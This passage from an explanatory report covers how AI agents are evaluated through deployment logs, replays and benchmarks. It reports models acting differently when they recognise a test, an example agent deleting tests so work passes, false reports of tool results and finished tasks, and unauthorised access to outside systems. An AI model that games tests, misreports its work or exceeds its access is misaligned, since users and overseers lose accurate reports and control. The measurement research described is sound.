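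Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read that model's logs and judge whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of the logs from each group of tests as evaluations. Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations mislabelled as evaluations mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

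A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Newer models raise the possibility far more often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 it tested considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

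It is harder to say how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during automated audits and scored how far any such awareness shaped what they did. The evidence linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

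In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), reports a direct experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

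Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents on long tasks that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

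This may be compatible with the drop for Fable 5.2, because the added line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour. The studies also used different tasks. Since recognising a test can shift results in either direction, an analyst can't apply a standard correction to a test score. Logs of real use largely avoid the problem because most requests come from people who want the work done.

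### Replaying old situations with a new model

In replay, the analyst gives a new model the opening part of a recorded episode and lets it continue from there. This combines the realism of logs with a test's fixed set of situations. In the formula, the w values come from the logs and the p values come from the new model.

In the invented example, an analyst could cut each log just after a failed repair, restore the project's files to their state at that point, and let another model take over. The two models would then face the same failures, including any that the new model would have avoided if it had started from the beginning.

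Repeated replays from a single point can also show whether the agent's choice varies on the same test, which ordinary logs can't show. The agent deleted 50 of the 200 ambiguous tests, or 25%. With only one attempt per test, this could mean that each test had a one-in-four chance of deletion, or that the agent was certain to delete those 50 and keep the other 150. Twenty replays from each point would distinguish these possibilities. If the agent always deleted some tests and never deleted others, the label "ambiguous" probably covers two different situations.

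OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues drew a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. They searched these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour. They also measured how often each known kind occurred, using a judge with fixed instructions, to forecast its frequency in the new model. After the model's release, they applied the same instructions to real traffic and compared the results.

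The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so its main results concern chat. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic.

### How good the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replays more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20. The paper assesses the revised forecasts, which the team finished after the model was in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

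In the most prominent result, replay correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts, a baseline made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and only four come from GPT-5.4. In three cases, the baseline recorded no failures for either the old or the new model, and the paper counts each tie as a wrong prediction. Without those three cases, replay was correct in 9 of 10 and the baseline in 7 of 10.

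The 13 cases are also the ones where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases for disallowed content, replay was right in 20 and the baseline in 16.

A simpler baseline, which predicts that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did better than Challenging Prompts. The team's main hypothesis was that replay would beat this baseline, and the data did not support it. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which makes a forecast of no change hard to improve on. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

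The kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presents as true something its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
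| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in false reports about tools almost exactly, even though the old model's rate gave no hint of it. It also predicted that the browser trick would nearly disappear, but the trick became three times as common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives figures for all 20 kinds. In eight of them, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in five of those eight the rate moved in the predicted direction. A company that sees a large change in a replay therefore has a reason to investigate, but does not yet have a reliable estimate of the new rate. The typical error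 was moderate, with a median factor of 1.5 across the releases the paper studied.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfectly realistic replay would have produced the same rates as real use, apart from random variation. Large gaps between the two accounted for most of the worst errors. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the live product's software, which it has since fixed. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

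The same check would be worth running on any agent before replaying its episodes with a different model. If the invented agent deleted the test in 6% of its logged episodes but in only 2% of replays of those episodes, the restored environment would probably lack something that affects the decision.

### Simulating an agent's tools

To replay a chat, the analyst mostly needs its text. A coding agent's episode is harder to replay because it may include hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original episode. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems risks causing the damage that the replay is meant to forecast.

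Williams and colleagues used another language model to supply the tool results. This simulator could read the original episode, so the same command could return the same result, including any temporary failures. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up how similar tools had responded in the past, and read from network services without changing anything. The original episode helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

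They tried this on about 120,000 episodes of OpenAI employees using coding agents, chosen from those where the complete state of the code was available. A third model then saw pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. With all the aids in place, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

Replayed episodes could have realistic endings and still show the agent deleting tests too often or too rarely. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is therefore more informative. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding episodes, the rates were, in OpenAI's description, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The team also used replays to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't compare those predictions with what GPT-5.5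 did after release, so the strongest evidence for replay still comes from chat.

### Replay with public data

Researchers outside the AI companies usually can't obtain recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether an old public collection could substitute for them. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT, and compared the resulting rates of misaligned behavior with the models' real rates.

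In the paper on Deployment Simulation, the estimates were typically within a factor of three, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to agents, however, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat is a poor match for agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Collections such as SWE-chat and AgentLogs contain more suitable situations, but an outsider would have to restore each project's files and simulate the tools. Someone with private data would then have to check whether the resulting rates match real use, as Sheahan and Carroll did for chat.

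Outsiders also have to judge replies without the model's raw reasoning. Judging without it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A judge that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding its doubts. Companies could have the same problem if reasoning becomes less readable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

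### Rare behaviour

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations. Replaying even a million agent episodes would be expensive, because each may involve hundreds of simulated tool calls. If an analyst replays 1,000 episodes and sees no incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

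A very large search can find rare incidents without revealing much about a tendency. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including tests and training runs. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and the company already knew about all four.

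Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one per 120 million. But all four occurred in cybersecurity tests from a single supplier, where a setup mistake had left the model connected to the internet although its instructions said it wasn't. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably involve no such situation. An earlier scan of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. To estimate how likely the models were to do this when they had the opportunity, one would need to count only the transcripts with the same setup mistake.

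Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. In the invented example, an analyst could replay 500 episodes with ambiguous tests and 100 with clear ones, then weight the two rates by 20% and 80%. This would estimate the rate for ambiguous tests much more precisely than replaying 600 episodes drawn at random. This approach helps only if the analyst already knows which situations are risky and the logs contain examples of them. OpenAI also continues to use fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, which its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside Deployment Simulation.

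### Situations that a new model creates

Replay also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Usage changed little between the GPT-5 models, so this assumption caused only modest errors, but Williams and colleagues caution against expecting the same after a large jump in capability. Developers who find that a new agent repairs simple tests reliably may start giving it ambiguous ones. If ambiguous tests rose from 20% to 50% of its work, an agent with the same tendencies as the invented one would delete about 13% of tests, while a replay of the old logs would have predicted 6%. A new tool or wider access could also introduce situations that the old logs don't contain.

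An agent's own actions also determine what it faces later in an episode. Most of OpenAI's forecasts rest on a single reply to each conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve them in preliminary experiments, but a coding agent can depart much further from the recorded episode than a chatbot can. A new model might ask the developer at the start whether an ambiguous test is still needed, and so rarely reach the point where the old agent deleted one. A replay that starts just after a failed repair would then measure the new model's behaviour in a situation it would rarely reach on its own.

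## What success in everyday use shows about capability

In the invented example, the coding agent repaired the fault in 700 of 1,000 episodes. That 70% success rate depends partly on the developers, who chose which tests to hand over and may have helped when the agent got stuck. Some may also have discarded failed attempts before they were logged. A success rate from everyday use can therefore be well above or below the agent's capability.

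### Which tasks people bring

Suppose the developers had 1,600 failing tests. They gave the agent the 1,000 that looked manageable, of which it repaired 700, and fixed the other 600 themselves. If the agent would have repaired 30% of those 600, its success rate on all the tests would be 55% (880 of 1,600). But the 30% is an assumption that can't be checked from the logs. The overall rate could be anywhere from 44%, if the agent would have failed on all 600, to 81%, if it would have repaired every one.

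Developers sort tasks by what they expect from AI, and this spoiled one of METR's experiments (METR, 2026). From August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

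The experiment therefore lost tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. It estimated time savings of 18% for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% for new recruits, and both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Logs have the opposite bias, because they lack the tasks for which people expected AI to be useless. METR points out in its study of its own staff's transcripts that a high success rate on the tasks people give AI is weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks they don't give it.

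The tasks people give agents also change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated market value of the average task rose by 27%. If people give better agents harder work, success rates may stay flat even as capability grows.

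### How much the user contributes

The same Anthropic study indicates how much success depends on the user. A judge rated each user's expertise at the task. Anthropic then compared sessions that matched on month, kind of work, subject, estimated value and the user's broad occupational group. "Verified success" means the judge considered the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit (a saved change to the project's code). A session "hit trouble" if the log contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts.

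| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These success rates depend on both the agents and their users, so an influx of novices could lower the overall rate even if the models were improving. The definition of success matters even more than the user's expertise, since novices succeeded in 15% of their sessions under one definition and 77% under the other.

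The gap between novices and others may be somewhat exaggerated, because the judge inferred expertise from the same log, partly from whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse. A session that goes badly could make its user look less expert.

It isn't obvious which column is closer to the agent's capability. Equipping an agent properly includes giving it a clear request, which favours the experts' sessions. But an expert may also tell the agent where the fault is, and then the success partly reflects the expert's skill. Suppose developers pointed out the faulty line in 150 of the 700 successful repairs in the invented example. The agent might have found some of those faults by itself, so without the hints it would have made between 550 and 700 of the repairs. The log can show which 150 episodes included a hint, but not how they would have ended without it.

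### Code that developers keep

Users often correct agents in everyday coding. In the current version of SWE-chat, Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections and reports of failure as pushback. Users sometimes push back because the agent made a mistake and sometimes to supply information they had left out. A session with several corrections can still end well, but its success rating doesn't separate the agent's work from the user's.

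Whether developers keep an agent's code seems a more objective measure. Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit in order and traced each line to the final commit. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived. Developers deleted most of the rest before committing, and agents overwrote a smaller part. Of the lines that agents didn't overwrite, 65.4% survived. Both figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to committed code.

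Whether code is kept is an imperfect measure of its quality. An agent may discard a temporary script after using it to locate a bug, and a developer may keep flawed code without checking it closely. Developers kept 65.0% of agents' lines in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in joint ones, which suggests that less scrutiny is at least part of the explanation.

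The share of agents' code that survived in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in September, but this rise does not measure how much agents improved in those five months. Over the same period, the number of sessions more than tripled, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Baumann and colleagues list these changes without saying which of them raised the survival figure. The spread of vibe coding can't explain the whole rise. At the September survival rates, any mixture of vibe-coded and joint sessions would give a figure between 55.9% and 65.0%, so survival must also have been lower in April within at least one of the two groups. Better agents could explain that difference, but so could the arrival of different developers and projects.

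Abandoned work also affects these figures, because SWE-chat lacks the sessions whose results developers discarded entirely. If those sessions made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the mean success score would fall from 73.2 to 51.2. Zero may be too low, because a developer can learn something useful from an attempt and still throw the code away. Scores for logged sessions can also be too low. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and found that users had often interrupted the agent before it could deliver anything, so those sessions are weak evidence of what the agent could have done.

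### What one success or one failure shows

A single verified success can show that an agent is able to do a particular task, which an average can't. If an agent once repaired a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run at the same time, then it can repair such a fault with the same scaffold and the same amount of help. This holds even if the developer chose the task or other attempts went unlogged. For this reason, METR accepts impressive one-off results as evidence of capability, despite its doubts about success rates.

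Before counting a success as evidence of capability, someone should check that the agent worked out the repair itself, without copying it from the project's history or getting the decisive step from the user. One success also doesn't show that the agent is reliable, and an agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts may be of little practical use.

A failure is much harder to interpret. The agent may have lacked a tool, received an unclear request, or had its session end too early. In cybersecurity tests cited by Kirgis and colleagues, results kept improving as evaluators raised the limit on how much text the agent could process, up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text). An agent can also fail by chance. If it has a 20% chance of completing a task, it will fail three times in a row about half the time. An analyst therefore needs repeated attempts with a high enough token limit before concluding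 that an agent can't do something, and everyday logs seldom contain them.

### How much time agents save

A user's time is another possible yardstick. If an agent does in one hour what would take a skilled engineer ten, that seems to indicate considerable capability. In its transcript study, METR tried to measure this from seven staff members' Claude Code transcripts of January 2026. It calculated a ratio for each person and day:

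time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

To estimate the time with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was working with several agents. To estimate the time without AI, one model summarised each transcript, keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 judged how long an experienced engineer familiar with the project would need to produce the successful results. Failed or abandoned work counted as zero hours, as did work that existed only because of the agent, such as configuring it. If someone typed messages in 12 windows (two hours) and GPT-5 estimated that the results would take eight hours without AI, the factor would be 8 / 2 = 4.

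The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may explain part of the range, but with only seven people, its effect is hard to separate from other differences in how they work.

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members gave estimates for 26 of their own transcripts, and another gave estimates for eight tasks from the finished work alone. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and mostly higher. Nobody separately checked whether the judge could distinguish successful work from failed work, and METR noticed that it tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining. Failures that drew no complaint can therefore be counted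 as time saved. The denominator, the user's own time, may also be too small, because someone who types one message and then spends half an hour reading the agent's code may be recorded as spending only ten minutes.

Task choice would remain a problem even with a perfect judge, because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help and do other work without it. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours on coding that would otherwise have taken 16, a factor of 4, and another four hours in meetings. The full eight hours of work would otherwise have taken 20, so the overall factor is 2.5.

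Access to an agent also changes what people decide to do, which METR calls task substitution. A researcher may build an elaborate chart because it now takes ten minutes, even though it wouldn't have been worth a day of unaided work. The full day still counts toward the factor. Among the eight finished tasks that one staff member assessed, 3.5 wouldn't have been done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. For these reasons, METR treats the factor as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive its staff became. The bound is soft because the estimates are rough and someone could gain even more from AI outside coding.

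Later evidence supports this caution. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and about the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect this gap if people spend part of the time they save on less valuable tasks. The speed and value figures may both be too high, because respondents were self-selected and because developers' estimates of the effect on their working time in METR's first experiment were too optimistic by about 40 percentage points.

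Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a version of METR's method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. Three models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much alone in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, the AI tools did much of the work. But for a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound on time saved. The method leaves out rejected changes, so it can't show how often the agents fail.

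### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

In its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic argues from everyday use that models can already handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If this is right, everyday logs understate what agents can do.

The main evidence is how long Claude Code works on a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median hardly changed from around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, although Anthropic released new models during this period. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each release. It infers that existing models could already have worked for longer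 and that users gradually let them.

A smooth rise in how long agents work does not by itself show that earlier agents had unused ability. It suggests that something besides new models contributed, and Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Growing trust would mean that the earlier agent could already do more than users asked of it, but an improved product might have made the agent capable of longer work that it couldn't do before. The rise may not have been smooth either, since Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reads Anthropic's data as showing a dip early in 2026 and then a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

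Anthropic attributes the dip, which began in mid-January, partly to a doubling of the user base and partly to people returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Such changes in users and projects could lengthen the longest turns as well as shorten them. Anthropic also acknowledges that duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner. The invented agent might repair a simple test in 40 seconds without help, and taking longer would not make it more autonomous.

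Two other findings bear more directly on capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both changes would also appear if staff had extended their trust at the same pace as the models improved, with no overhang at any point. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The estimate measures human working time, and Anthropic says it isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. Because the model fails at half of such tasks, a user who needs dependable results has good reason to delegate shorter ones.

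SWE-chat reports a newer 99.9th percentile for Claude Code, 55 minutes, but its users are open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, so the figure isn't a direct continuation of Anthropic's series. Anthropic's later study of expertise instead counted actions per prompt, which averaged about ten, and a typical prompt led to about five in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. These figures describe how people divide the work with an agent, but they don't show whether the agent would succeed if people delegated more.

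A change in Claude Code's default settings complicates the comparison over time. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would do this review by default on most individual and team plans. If turns have become longer since then, the new default may be part of the reason.

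Anthropic could test the overhang directly by letting randomly chosen sessions run longer than usual without approval and comparing the quality of the finished work with that of other sessions. If quality held up, the models could handle more autonomy than they usually get.

### Giving every agent the same tasks

Benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, rather than tasks chosen by users. This allows comparisons that ordinary logs don't, because two agents seldom attempt the same task in everyday use. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) used 9,374 logs from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted each of 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

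Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed attempts were longer than successful ones for each of the 19 agents, by between 14% and 112%. Harder tasks take more steps and also fail more often, so an analyst with only one agent's logs might mistake long runs for a sign of trouble and stop them early. When they compared different agents on the same task, the relationship reversed. Successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful attempts were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. This doesn't prove that extra steps help, since stronger agents may simply work more thoroughly, but it does show that the pattern in a single agent's logs was a poor guide to what separates success from failure on a given task.

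The shared tasks also help separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Two agents with the same recent Claude model in different scaffolds had the same result, success or failure, on 85% to 93% of tasks. Agents with the same scaffold and different models had the same result on 47% to 88%. The gap in success rates between scaffolds shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 0.9 over three generations of Claude models. The model therefore mattered more than the choice among these scaffolds, all of which were good enough for a public leaderboard. A scaffold that lacks an essential tool could still limit a strong model.

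People's sense of which tasks are easy is an unreliable guide to what agents can do. Twelve of the tasks needed at most ten changed lines in one file, and human annotators had expected each to take less than an hour, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. The best agent on each task always found the right file, but Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that in ten cases it changed the program at the wrong level, treating a symptom instead of the cause. Developers who select tasks that look easy may therefore still include some that agents can't do. However, each agent had only one attempt per task, the strongest ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and a failure on a benchmark can also come from a fault in the task.

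Faults in benchmark tasks can be common. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined logs from tau-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a written policy as it looks up bookings and handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks flawed. Nine had expected answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

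The score, called pass^5, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of five independent attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks. It measures reliability, which can't be measured with a single attempt per task. If the invented agent had a 70% chance of repairing each test on every attempt, its pass^5 would be 0.7⁵, or 17%. If it always repaired 70% of the tests and never the other 30%, its pass^5 would be 70%. The 1,000 logged episodes are consistent with both cases.

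Removing the flawed tasks from tau-Bench Airline raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those tasks made up half the benchmark, so the average on them must have been about 1.6%. Agents could hardly ever pass them consistently, so the original score badly understated what the agents could do.

The corrected score may be somewhat too high. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and told their judges to look for flaws only in failed attempts, so they would miss tasks that let an agent pass when it shouldn't. Careful reviewers also disagree about which tasks are flawed. A separate review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25, and GPT-5 flagged 35.

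Even a sound benchmark score can leave out what matters in use. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of the valid tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. They also cite METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, often because the code is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

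Some researchers now build benchmarks from everyday logs to get closer to real work. SWE-Together, for example, turns SWE-chat sessions into tasks that any agent can attempt, with a simulated user who replies as the work proceeds. All agents get the same requests from real projects, but only requests that developers chose to give an agent, in sessions whose results they didn't abandon.

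## How episodes are relabelled by the outcome achieved

Outcome relabelling replaces an episode's original request with one that the episode fulfils. In the 90 invented episodes that ended with a working logging function, it would replace the request to fix the test with one such as "add a logging function", so the episodes would count as successes. Researchers developed the technique to train robots and later adapted it to train language-model agents. Most of their evidence is therefore about how well agents learn from the new labels, and much less of it is about whether the labels are true.

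### Learning from a missed target

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the only reward comes from reaching the target, a program that has not yet reached it has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method therefore stores each episode with its original goal and again with a goal that the agent reached.

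"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests relabelling on a row of switches, where the agent flips one switch at a time to match a target pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping at random would practically never find the right one. A standard algorithm could learn the task with up to 13 switches, and with 50 when relabelling was added.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best version used four or eight replacement goals for each step, chosen from positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Positions chosen at random from all of training worked less well. On a physical robot, the lifting program succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the team retrained it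 with small errors in the box's position.

### The formal definition

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give a compact definition. An episode consists of a goal g followed by states (s), actions (a) and rewards (r). Relabelling keeps the states and actions, swaps g for another goal g′ and recalculates every reward:

(g, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …) → (g′, s₁, a₁, R(s₂, g′), s₂, a₂, R(s₃, g′), …)

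R(s, g′) is the reward for arriving in state s when the goal is g′. Andrychowicz and colleagues use −1 for every step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a step that meets it. Suppose a robot is meant to slide a puck 50 cm, but the puck stops at 30 cm. Every reward is −1 under the original goal. If the goal is changed to 30 cm, the final reward becomes 0 and the episode becomes an example of success.

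An episode can also be relabelled with a goal that the agent didn't reach. In an example from Matthews and colleagues, somebody passes the dentist while walking to the supermarket. The walk is a successful example of going to the dentist and an unsuccessful example of going to the office. The hindsight method uses a goal that the agent reached because this guarantees a success to learn from.

Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. A puck hit with a certain force slides 30 cm whatever the robot was aiming for, so the relabelled episode still correctly records what the action caused. However, the robot might have hit the puck differently if its goal had been 30 cm, so the training algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions that the agent's current strategy would not have chosen.

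Language agents meet these conditions less well. A program can compare a puck's position with a target, but no formula determines whether an episode fulfils a request written in English, so a language model usually has to judge. The user is also part of the agent's environment, and the user's replies depend on the goal. A developer who had asked for a logging function would have replied differently from one who had asked for a test to be repaired. An episode with several user messages may therefore make little sense when relabelled with a new request.

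### Writing a new request for a failed episode

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed episodes in four stages. The first stage sorts failures into six types, such as incomplete work, a violated constraint or a tool error. It discards episodes that crashed without producing anything useful or that contain major errors, such as invented observations. In the second stage, a language model lists what the agent achieved and the facts it found, using only what the tool results support.

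In the third stage, GPT-4o-mini reads this list and writes a request that the episode would fulfil. The request should sound like something a user would ask and be about as complex as the original. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, then reads the whole episode and checks every claim in the request. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and both scores must normally reach a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 worked best. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts. If no attempt passes both models, the procedure can still accept a request to which GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, without a check by the second model. The fourth stage converts the accepted pairs into training data.

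Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and on ToolBench, which requires calls to online services. GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen because it is weak, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful WebArena episodes, and the procedure relabelled 2,144 of the failures for $2.98 in total. Ding then trained other models and tested them on 200 WebArena tasks not used to collect the data. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.8% when trained on the successes alone and 26.5% when the relabelled failures were added. Across four models and both benchmarks, the gain was 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

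### Listing every goal the agent achieved

Even in a successful episode, an agent may also achieve goals along the way that its final state no longer shows. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Hindsight Supervised Learning, in which a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads each episode of a much smaller agent, Llama-3.2-1B, and lists every goal the agent achieved. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the large model notes the agent's location and what it is carrying after each step. It then compares these notes with six kinds of goal, such as putting a clean object in a given place.

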